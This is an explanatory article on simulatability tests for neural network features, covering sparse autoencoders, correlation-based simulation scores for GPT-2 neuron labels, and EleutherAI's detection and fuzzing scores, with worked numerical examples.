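# Simulatability tests of whether an observer understands a network feature

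## What is a simulatability test of a network feature?

A simulatability test measures how well an observer can predict what a machine-learning system will do on inputs the observer has not seen. In a test of a network feature, the observer predicts one internal quantity of a neural network rather than the network's final answer. The observer, a person or a language model, first studies evidence about the feature, such as a short verbal description or a set of inputs on which it is active. The observer then predicts the feature's behaviour on new inputs, and the experimenter compares these predictions with the values the network produces. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, need such tests because an explanation of a feature can look convincing on the examples that suggested it but fail on other inputs.

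### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation on that input, from the numbers in earlier layers. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so their neurons have a separate activation on every token. A neuron fires on a token when its activation there is clearly above zero.

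A feature is an internal quantity of a network, either a single neuron or a learned direction (a weighted combination of many neurons), that has a numerical value for each input. Many researchers have found single neurons awkward to study, usually because a neuron tends to fire in varied and seemingly unrelated contexts (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*). A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the network fits in the extra directions by keeping them at nearly right angles to one another.

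A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that searches for such directions. It learns to rewrite the larger model's internal state as a few active features out of many thousands or millions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the company Anthropic. If $x$ is the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at one token, the SAE computes an activation $f_i(x)$ for every feature $i$ and rebuilds the state as

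$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training penalises the distance between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and also the total size of the activations, and the penalty on size drives most activations to zero. The largest of these SAEs had about 34 million features, yet on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The rebuilt state captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the original, so up to about a third of the variation fell outside the features altogether.

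One of the 34 million features fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The passages that activate it most strongly include one about a traveller hurrying to reach the bridge before sunset and one comparing another structure's colour to the bridge's. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Someone who names it "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" predicts that it will fire on the next passage about the bridge and stay near zero on an unrelated topic such as tax law.

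### Why many features resist a short name

Templeton and colleagues picked the bridge feature because it is easy to interpret, and they warn that it does not represent other features. For other features, the obvious name is often wrong. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a neuron in a network that classifies scenes. The neuron fires on grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby, so "grass" is a bad name for it. A method that picks names from a fixed list of objects will never find a better one. Another neuron in the paper fires on both dog faces and cupcakes.

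Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a similar problem in language models. A "flower" feature may fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. The researchers suggest that either the feature does not capture a concept people would recognise or its name is too loose. One such failure cannot show which explanation is right.

A feature's label is a short verbal description of what the feature responds to or does; papers also call it an explanation or an interpretation. Even an accurate label may not identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted the labels that human experts had written for 722 SAE features in two language models. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 percent of the features had the same label as at least one other. The label "plural nouns" was given to 101 features in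 18 layers. The experts' notes record differences between these features that the label omits. One fires in algebra contexts, and another fires mainly on the objects of prepositions, with the remark "not sure if spurious". The labels average about three words, which leaves little room for such detail. The collection leans heavily towards grammatical number, so features in a broader sample would probably share labels less often.

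Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the difficulty arises because humans and machines have differing concepts, and that people will need new words for the machine ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that large SAE dictionaries and their labels do not yet give a reliable inventory of what a trained model contains.

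A simulatability test can avoid some of the problems with labels by not using one. Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature can be interpretable even if its meaning doesn't fit into a few words. For them, a feature is interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell inputs that activate it from inputs that do not. They also avoid labels for a practical reason. When a test uses a label, a low score may come from a bad label, a bad feature or a badly worded prompt to the model that wrote the label, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

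### From whole models to single features

The word "simulatability" originally had a much stricter meaning in this literature. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used it for a kind of transparency in which a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Whether a model meets this standard depends on its size rather than its type, and Lipton noted that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. Lipton used a separate term, "decomposability", for the property that each part of a model has an intuitive explanation. Today's feature tests combine the two ideas by applying simulation to a single part of a model.

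*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) made simulation measurable with two kinds of experiment. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The person no longer has to follow the model's arithmetic, so the test can be used on networks of any size. But a pass proves less, because a person can pass by predicting well with a rule of thumb. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited an existing example, the intrusion test for topic models (programs that sort words into themes), in which a person looks for the word that does not belong in a theme.

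Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an experiment that later work often returns to. They call a model simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs". They also take successful prediction as a sign that the person understands why the model answers as it does, which is a separate claim. Thirty-two students predicted the outputs of two classifiers, one that judged whether a film review was positive and one that judged from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then saw the 16 examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions on the same new inputs. Any gain in accuracy between the rounds measures what the explanations added. In the counterfactual test, students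 predicted the model's output on an edited version of an input, which is easier to run at scale than having people invent the edits.

Four precautions set this design apart from earlier ones:

- The explained examples and the test inputs were different, so that an explanation could not give away the answer.
- The comparison was with students' accuracy after they had seen the same examples unexplained.
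- Correct and incorrect model predictions were equally common, so that a student could not score well by giving the true answer to each item.
- Students had to answer every item, which removed the advantage of explanations that apply only to a few easy cases.

With these controls most of the benefit disappeared. Across 2,166 responses and five explanation methods, two gains stood out. LIME, a method that lists the input features that weighed most in a decision, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points from about 71 percent. A method that points to a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could have missed smaller benefits. The two gains also come from twenty comparisons that divide the same responses in two ways, so one of them could easily be luck. Students also rated each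 explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind the model's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions, which is a good reason to test people rather than ask them whether they understand.

Researchers still run simulatability tests on whole models, now often with language models as the observers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) keeps the before-and-after design and uses both human users and language-model judges. But a capable observer can often predict a model's output without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only a task description and the names of the classes. On several datasets it matched the classifier's output more than 70 percent of the time, mostly by solving the task itself. When the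 researchers replaced the class names with neutral codes, the best-scoring "explanation" was a dummy that only revealed which code stood for which class.

That shortcut is less useful for a single feature. Anyone can work out the right answer for a film review, but nobody knows in advance what feature number 31,164,353 does, so an observer with no evidence has little to go on. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people on internal units. To their knowledge, they were the first to measure how well people predict intermediate activations. Participants looked at reference images for one unit of an image classifier, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They received no verbal description of the unit.

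Language models made the approach possible at scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of the older model GPT-2. A simulator (a model that acts as the observer) then predicted each neuron's activations from its label. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons, far more than human participants could have worked through.

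Good feature labels do not necessarily help an observer predict the whole model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model observer a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to judge whether the edit would change a particular behaviour. Some observers could also look up the 15 most active SAE features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per request. They predicted no better than observers who read only the conversation. A high score on a test of predicting features therefore cannot replace a test of predicting behaviour.

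### The parts of a test

Every test of a feature has the same six parts, however much the details differ. The first is the evidence. It may be a label or a set of exemplars, which are inputs that the observer sees together with the feature's activations on them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* defines the full pool for neuron $i$ as

$$E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

that is, all inputs on which the activation exceeds a threshold $\eta_i$. In practice its researchers kept the 15 images that activated the neuron most, with the active regions marked, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Exemplars chosen this way show the feature only at its strongest.

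The second part is the observer, a person or a simulator. The third is a set of held-out inputs, which nobody used to write the label or chose as exemplars. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the evidence for a feature description largely by the inputs used to test it. Selected activating examples alone count as weak evidence. Correct predictions on unseen inputs, both activating and non-activating, count as moderate evidence, and the strongest evidence comes from hard cases that separate the feature from similar ones.

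The fourth part is the form of the answer, which may be a number for every word, a yes or no for a whole passage, or a choice from a fixed set. The last is a forced-choice task, which has a known success rate for guessing. The fifth part is the score, which is a correlation for numbers and usually the percentage correct for choices. The sixth is the baseline, the score an observer would reach without the evidence.

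| Test | Evidence | Observer | Held-out inputs | Answer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, forward test (whole model) | 16 examples with predictions, then with explanations | Students | 16 or 32 new reviews or records | The model's output | Accuracy before explanations |
| Borowski and colleagues | Reference images | Lay people and experts | Two photographs | The one that activates the unit strongly | 50% by guessing; accuracy with no reference images |
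| Anthropic, contrastive test | Passages with activations, no label | Claude | Two sentences that differ in one concept | The one that activates the feature | 50% by guessing |
| Paulo and Belrose, intruder test | Four activating passages | People and language models | A fifth passage, mixed in with the four | The passage that does not activate the feature | 20% by guessing |

In the intruder test, the observer sees the evidence and the test item together, and has to work out the pattern and spot the exception in one step.

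### When a feature fires and what it causes

An observer can predict what text activates a feature or how the feature affects the network's output. Templeton and colleagues sought to establish two claims for each feature. Specificity means that when the feature is active, the relevant concept is reliably present in the text. Influence on behaviour means that an intervention on the feature's activation inside the network produces a relevant change in the output. For the bridge feature, the claim about influence would predict that the model will start to write about the bridge if an experimenter holds the feature at a high value.

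Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a causal test that changes only the network's input. Participants saw an image with a square patch covering one of two places and judged which placement would change a unit's activation more. This is counterfactual simulation for a single unit. It tests whether people know what in the image drives the unit, but not whether they know how the unit affects the network's output.

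An observer may be able to predict when a feature fires but not how it affects the model's output, or the reverse. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that a feature may fire reliably on sentences with a positive tone while the model relies on something else to judge tone. A test of when the feature fires would not detect this. Labels often mix the two kinds of description without indicating which is which. In the collection that McCann counted, "plural nouns" describes what makes a feature fire, while "promotes plural verbs", the label of 18 other features, describes what a feature does to the next word. An observer who reads only "promotes plural verbs" has to guess which words would make that feature fire.

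## How is a simulator scored by correlation?

In their 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had the simulator predict a neuron's activation on each word of a new text, and they scored each label by how well the predictions correlated with the true activations. Researchers still use this score, for example in *NeuronScope* (2026).

### Writing the label

The researchers studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. They ran it on tens of thousands of 64-token passages of internet text and recorded the activation of every neuron on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 five passages with the highest activations and asked it to label the neuron.

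The researchers set negative activations to zero, rescaled the rest so that the highest became 10, and rounded to whole numbers. GPT-4 then received each passage as a list, with a token and its activation on every line. Many neurons don't fire on most tokens, which leaves long runs of zeros in the list. According to Zhang and Wang (2026), who reconstruct the procedure in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, if a neuron fired on fewer than 20 percent of tokens, the prompt also singled out the tokens with non-zero activations so that GPT-4 could focus on them.

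### Predicting the activations

A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, read the label and a new passage without any activations, and predicted a value from 0 to 10 for every token. Bills and colleagues found a quicker way to get these predictions than asking for them and reading the reply. Their method uses the probabilities that a language model computes, at each position in a text, for every token that could come next.

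They wrote out the new passage as the same kind of list but put the word "unknown" wherever an activation belonged. Then they ran the whole list through GPT-4 once. Just before each "unknown", GPT-4 had already computed probabilities for all the tokens that could have stood in that place, including the numbers from 0 to 10. If $p_t(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$ after token $t$, the predicted activation is

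$$s_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_t(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_t(k)}$$

The prediction is an expected value, the average of the possible answers weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose GPT-4 puts a probability of 0.5 on the number 0, 0.2 on 8 and 0.3 on 10. The prediction is then $0.2 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.6$, even though the most likely answer is 0. It therefore reflects the simulator's uncertainty, which a written reply would not. Because every place in the list holds "unknown", a bad guess early in the passage cannot mislead the simulator later.

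The drawback is that the experimenter needs to see the probabilities, which most companies that sell access to language models do not reveal. This kept Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the interpretability lab Transluce from using most commercial models as simulators in their own version of the test, described in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) goes back to the obvious method and prompts Google's Gemini Flash to write a list of numbers between 0 and 10.

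### The formula

Let $a_t$ be the neuron's true activation on token $t$, and let $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ be the averages of the predicted and true values. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The numerator grows when predictions and activations are high on the same tokens, and the denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score near 0 means they don't help predict the activations. The sums run over the tokens of all test passages together. Scoring each passage separately would fail when a neuron stays at zero throughout a passage, because its activations have no variation there and the formula would divide by zero.

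Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions account for after the best rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent and a score of 0.15 to about 2 percent.

Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, so a simulator that predicts 2 wherever the neuron fires at 10, and 0 wherever it is silent, gets a perfect score. This is reasonable, because someone who reads the label "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" learns where to expect activity but not how large it will be.

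Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test, in which they put the predicted activations back into GPT-2 XL and measured how much its output changed. This took too much computation to run widely. They found that correlation was a reasonable substitute, according to the lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).

### Which passages go into the test

Test passages are hard to choose for neurons that rarely fire. Five random passages contain 320 tokens, and a neuron that fires once in ten thousand tokens will probably not fire on any of them, which leaves nothing to correlate. Bills and colleagues therefore used two versions of the score, a random-only version with five random passages and a top-and-random version that adds five passages on which the neuron fires most strongly. The added passages ensure that the test contains some activity. Top-and-random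 scores vary less from sample to sample, but they mostly reflect how the neuron behaves when it fires most strongly.

The evidence used to write the label also favours strong activations. Bills and colleagues got their best scores by showing GPT-4 only the passages with the top activations, and including passages with weaker activations lowered the scores, as Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) recount in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*. This is a little circular, because if the test passages also come largely from the top of the neuron's range, the label has an advantage whether or not it describes the neuron's ordinary behaviour.

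### What the labels scored on GPT-2 XL

Most scores were low. The average across the network was about 0.15, and scores fell in the later layers. When the researchers applied the method to networks larger than GPT-2 XL, the scores were even lower.

OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700, or 0.6 percent, when they audited the released labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. OpenAI's researchers did not find most of the well-explained neurons very interesting. The more interesting ones tended to depend on context. One fires on "together" only when "get" comes before it, and another fires where a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5.

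For comparison, contractors also wrote labels by hand. These scored better than GPT-4's but still low, so a better label writer would have closed only part of the gap. The rest must come from the neurons, many of which may have no short description, or from the simulator. GPT-4 was a worse simulator than a person, so some good labels probably scored low because GPT-4 misapplied them.

Several changes did raise the scores. More capable models wrote better labels. GPT-4 also improved its own labels when the researchers asked it for possible counterexamples, ran these through GPT-2 XL and let it revise the labels using the true activations. Training the network under study with a different activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's summed input into its output) helped too.

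### Looking for directions that score well

Bills and colleagues tried to separate the two remaining causes by keeping the same explainer and simulator and changing the feature. They started from a random direction in the network's internal state instead of a neuron, and had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations as usual. Then they held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its true activations correlated better with them. GPT-4 wrote a new label for the adjusted direction, and they repeated the cycle many times.

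In layer 10, the directions found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. The average direction scored higher than about 98.5 percent of those neurons. The same GPT-4 was used for both, so a good part of the low scores must be due to the neurons themselves, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Finding the direction that best matches a fixed list of predictions amounts to a linear regression, and a direction in GPT-2 XL has more than a thousand adjustable weights. With that much freedom, a direction can match almost any label on the passages used for fitting, so only a score on other passages is informative. Even then, a high score shows only that the network's state contains the information, not that the network uses it. Sparse autoencoders avoid the circularity of fitting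 a direction to its own label, since they learn their directions from the activations alone.

### Why broad labels score well

A high score can also be misleading. One neuron in GPT-2 XL fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" gets a high score for this neuron, although it is wrong about most of them. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use this case to argue that the score depends too much on recall.

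Recall is the share of a feature's activations that the label covers. Precision is the share of the words covered by the label that activate the feature. The label "stop" has perfect recall for this neuron but poor precision.

A small example shows how the score handles this. Take 20 words, three of which are "stop". The neuron fires at 10 on the two that belong to "don't stop" and at 0 on the one in "bus stop". It is also at 0 on the other 17 words. The simulator, which has only the label "the word 'stop'", predicts 10 on all three and 0 elsewhere. The true activations average 1 and the predictions average 1.5. The products in the numerator add up to 170, and the sums of squares are 180 for the activations and 255 for the predictions, so

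$$\rho = \frac{170}{\sqrt{180 \times 255}} \approx 0.79$$

A third of the simulator's positive predictions are wrong, but the label still scores just below 0.8, which OpenAI treated as the score of a good explanation. If the sample doesn't include "bus stop", the predictions match the activations exactly and the score is 1.

It is tempting to blame the correlation formula, but that would be a mistake. For a feature that is either on or off, and rarely on, both averages are close to zero and the formula reduces to roughly

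$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

In the example this gives $\sqrt{2/3 \times 1} \approx 0.82$, close to the exact value. The formula treats precision and recall the same way, so a label that is too broad lowers the score as much as one that is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares many ways of scoring labels within one framework and finds that Pearson correlation is one of the few that pass its two sanity checks.

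The problem is how the passages are sampled. Suppose a feature responds to "don't stop" and "can't stop", which are equally common and together make up one in twenty uses of "stop", and that "stop" occurs once in every 10,000 words. Five random passages then have only about a 3 percent chance of containing "stop" at all. The five top passages all contain one of the two phrases, because they were chosen for activating the feature most strongly. The test therefore nearly always includes the cases that a narrow label would miss, but hardly ever includes the cases that a broad label gets wrong.

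| Label | Correlation over the whole corpus | Usual top-and-random score |
|---|---|---|
| Every "stop" | about 0.22 | about 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" only | about 0.71 | about 0.7 |

With these made-up but plausible frequencies, the test ranks the two labels in the wrong order. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because larger SAEs have narrower features, which have more near misses.

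Huang and colleagues give a similar argument with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. The score drops only if a random passage contains "2001", and if a fraction $n$ of all passages do, the chance that at least one of five does is

$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

When one passage in a thousand contains "2001", a label with a precision of 0.5 gets a perfect score about 99.5 percent of the time.

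They also measured the errors directly, on 300 randomly chosen neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences, and they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired. The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

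The simulation score is supposed to favour recall, but it measures recall only on the passages where the neuron fires most strongly. Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero, which can explain the low recall they found. Their standard is strict, since a neuron in GPT-2 XL can be slightly above zero for no interesting reason, and the labels would probably have looked better with a higher threshold. Their result still shows that a label with an excellent score may describe only the strongest activations, and may describe even those too broadly.

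A label can also score high by being long. A label listing both triggers of the Section 1 neuron, dog faces and cupcakes, would predict its activity well, with no penalty for joining two unrelated things. Zhang and Wang object that researchers often use such scores as evidence that a feature stands for a single concept, which the scores do not measure. They limit label length so that a label cannot become a list.

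### Simulators trained for the job

Choi and colleagues wanted to label all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Prompting a large model with long instructions was too expensive at that scale, so they trained a copy of the same small model only to simulate. It reads a label and a passage and directly outputs a number from 0 to 10 for each token, so the input no longer needs an "unknown" after every token.

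Training the simulator required good labels, which nobody had, so the researchers did it in two rounds. They first trained a simulator on labels picked at random from a language model's suggestions for about 2,000 neurons. They then used this simulator to find the best suggestion for each neuron in a new set of 2,000, and trained a second simulator on those suggestions.

A fast simulator also makes it practical to score many candidate labels for each neuron. Choi and colleagues asked for 25 or more per neuron and kept the one with the highest score. The candidates can vary widely in quality. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, "tokens with specific capitalized letters" scored 0.28, and a label that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Choosing the best of many inflates the winning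 score somewhat, because some labels win by luck on the passages used for choosing. On fresh passages, the winning labels scored 0.04 lower on average.

For 100 neurons, Choi and colleagues compared these automatic labels with labels written by one of the researchers, a human expert. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could check the simulator's score while revising. On fresh passages, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55. The difference partly reflects the number of attempts, since the machine had 25 per neuron and the expert used about three. The simulator might also have scored machine-written labels too high because it was trained on them. The researchers repeated the comparison using the method of Bills and colleagues, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model without special training, as the simulator. The automatic labels still scored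 higher, at 0.38 against 0.34.

The ranking stayed the same when the simulator changed, but the same labels scored more than a third lower. A simulation score therefore means little unless we know which simulator produced it. We also cannot attribute the difference between 0.61 here and 0.15 for GPT-2 XL to better labelling, because Choi and colleagues studied a different network on different text, and their test used 20 top passages and only 5 random ones.

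The random passages are there to penalise broad labels. By the argument above, they will catch a label as broad as "nouns", which applies to almost any text, but not one like "stop", which is wrong only in a few specific places. After people used the labels to look for the causes of a model's mistakes, Choi and colleagues similarly concluded that they needed a score based on precision, which would also test related contexts where the neuron does not activate.

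Training a simulator may teach it connections between the wording of labels and the activations that no human reader would make, and the simulator would then give high scores to labels that people cannot use. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Bills and colleagues had a similar worry about GPT-4, and they checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

A simulator can be something other than an ordinary language model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) applies the test to image networks. Its simulator is CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP predicts activations for whole images, and the paper scores these predictions by their correlation with the true activations.

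### The cost of a number for every word

The original method was expensive, as OpenAI acknowledged at the time. For each neuron, GPT-4 had to simulate ten passages, processing several tokens for each token of text. Researchers soon tried cheaper simulators. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a smaller OpenAI model. Choi and colleagues reduced the total cost to about 4.6 cents per neuron. About a quarter of this was for simulation, and most of the rest was for writing the labels.

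Labelling and scoring features is expensive when a network has millions of SAE features. Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this for 1.5 million features with the older methods and commercial models costs about $200,000, or 13 cents per feature. At that price, the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues extracted from GPT-4 would cost about $2 million. Testing precision properly would cost more, because it requires many extra passages in which the label applies. Gao and colleagues judged this too expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used labels made of short word patterns, which a computer can check against large amounts of text without a language model.

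Others kept the verbal label and asked the simulator an easier question. The research group EleutherAI objected to the cost of simulation and its bias toward recall. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes its replacements, in which the simulator gives a yes or no for each passage instead of a number for each token. Scoring five examples this way took about 4 seconds, against 74 for simulation, and labelling and scoring the 1.5 million features cost about $1,300.

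## How do detection, fuzzing and other yes-or-no scores work?

EleutherAI's cheaper tests treat a feature's label as a classifier. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, an observer who has read the label should be able to say whether a given passage activates the feature. How strongly the feature fires matters less, because SAE features rarely fire. The researchers estimate that fewer than one passage in 10,000 activates a given feature.

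### Why yes or no may be enough

Imagine a predictor that knows only whether the feature is on. It predicts the feature's average non-zero activation wherever the feature fires, and zero everywhere else. The researchers expect such a predictor to account for most of the variation in the activations, and a short calculation shows when they are right. Suppose the feature fires on a small fraction $p$ of tokens, where its activations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The total variance is $p(1-p)\mu^2 + p\sigma^2$, and the predictor accounts for the first term. When $p$ is tiny, its share of the variance is about

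$$\frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\mu)^2}$$

The share is 80 percent if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 50 percent if the two are equal. So the argument works for features that always fire at about the same strength, and less well for features with many faint activations and a few very strong ones. A yes-or-no test treats faint and strong activations alike, so it matters a good deal which part of the range is tested.

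### Detection

In detection, the simulator reads the label and five short passages in random order. It marks each passage 1 if it expects the feature to fire and 0 if not, without having to say which word is responsible. The researchers tested each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The score is the share of correct answers.

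The prompt also contains a few solved examples. In one, the label is about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position", but the answer given lists a passage about a tackle and a guard as a match and one about a defensive end as a non-match. Simulators can probably handle one puzzling example, but it shows how much room a label leaves for interpretation, even when people write the answers.

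### Fuzzing

Fuzzing puts some of the words in a passage between double angle brackets, and the observer judges whether the right words are marked. The brackets enclose either the words on which the feature fires or other words. A passage counts as right only if every marked word fits the label. Fuzzing is close to simulation, because a sparse feature is at zero on nearly every word and simulating it mostly means picking out the few words where it isn't.

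The source of the wrongly marked passages affects what the test measures. In the test's first version, in 2024, EleutherAI put the wrong marks into passages that activate the feature, so the topic gave no hint and the simulator had to judge the marked words. Simulators agreed with detection on the activating passages but failed to reject the wrong marks, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. Later software, which Chen (2026) describes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, puts the wrong marks into passages that don't activate the feature. A simulator can then succeed by noticing that the topic is wrong, and the placement of the marks can also reveal the answer.

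### One feature under both tests

An invented example shows how the verdicts become numbers. A feature fires on the word "the" in cooking instructions such as "drain the pasta", and it has two candidate labels: "the word 'the'", which omits the context, and "the word 'the' in cooking instructions".

The tests have the same make-up as EleutherAI's in 2024. Detection uses 50 activating and 20 random passages, and fuzzing uses 50 correctly and 20 wrongly marked passages. A true positive (TP) is a correct yes, a false positive (FP) a wrong yes, a true negative (TN) a correct no and a false negative (FN) a wrong no. Then

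$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on items where yes is correct and the accuracy on items where no is correct.

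| Label | Test | Yes, of 50 where yes is correct | Yes, of 20 where no is correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | Detection | 50 | 17 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| "the" | Fuzzing | 48 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "the" in cooking instructions | Detection | 44 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| "the" in cooking instructions | Fuzzing | 46 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

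With the label "the", the simulator outputs yes for all 50 activating passages, since each contains the word. It also outputs yes for 17 of the 20 random passages, because most English passages contain "the". Precision and F1 are fairly high, at $50/67 \approx 0.75$ and $100/117 \approx 0.85$, but balanced accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 3/20) = 0.575$, little better than guessing.

F1 and balanced accuracy give different results because F1, like precision, depends on the proportion of activating passages. If 50 of 70 passages are activating, a simulator that labels every passage as activating gets an F1 of 0.83. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 whatever the proportion, which is why EleutherAI used that measure.

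Fuzzing misses the fault and gives the worse label a slightly higher score. The wrongly marked words are ones like "pasta" or "and", never a "the" outside a recipe, so the simulator is never tested on a case that the short label gets wrong.

Something similar happened with a real feature of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The feature fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information in a formal or descriptive tone. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. When the simulator was given "is" in brackets, it identified a linking verb. Without the brackets, it rejected passages where the feature fires and accepted others where it doesn't. For this reason, the researchers recommend running both tests.

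Detection catches an overly broad label only if the label's words are common. If the label is "stop" and the feature fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", 20 random passages will rarely contain the word, and the label gets a nearly perfect score. Even when a label does cause false alarms, 20 passages may not reveal them. Suppose a label leads the simulator to say yes to 1 percent of non-activating passages. The simulator will make no errors on 20 of those passages about 82 percent of the time ($0.99^{20}$). But if only one passage in 10,000 activates the feature, about 99 of every 100 passages the simulator accepts from ordinary text will be false alarms. Precision on a test with many activating passages is therefore almost useless for estimating precision on ordinary text.

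### Scores that use no verdicts

Two other methods in the same paper get a score without asking a model for an answer. Surprisal scoring uses the probability that a language model gives to a whole passage. The model first reads a few descriptions, each followed by sentences that fit, and then the label under test. If the label is informative, a passage that fits it should become less surprising. For a passage $x$ and a label $z$, the information value of the label is

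$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is a dummy label that is the same for every feature, "Various unrelated sentences". Subtracting the second term removes the difference between passages that are easy to predict anyway and passages that are hard.

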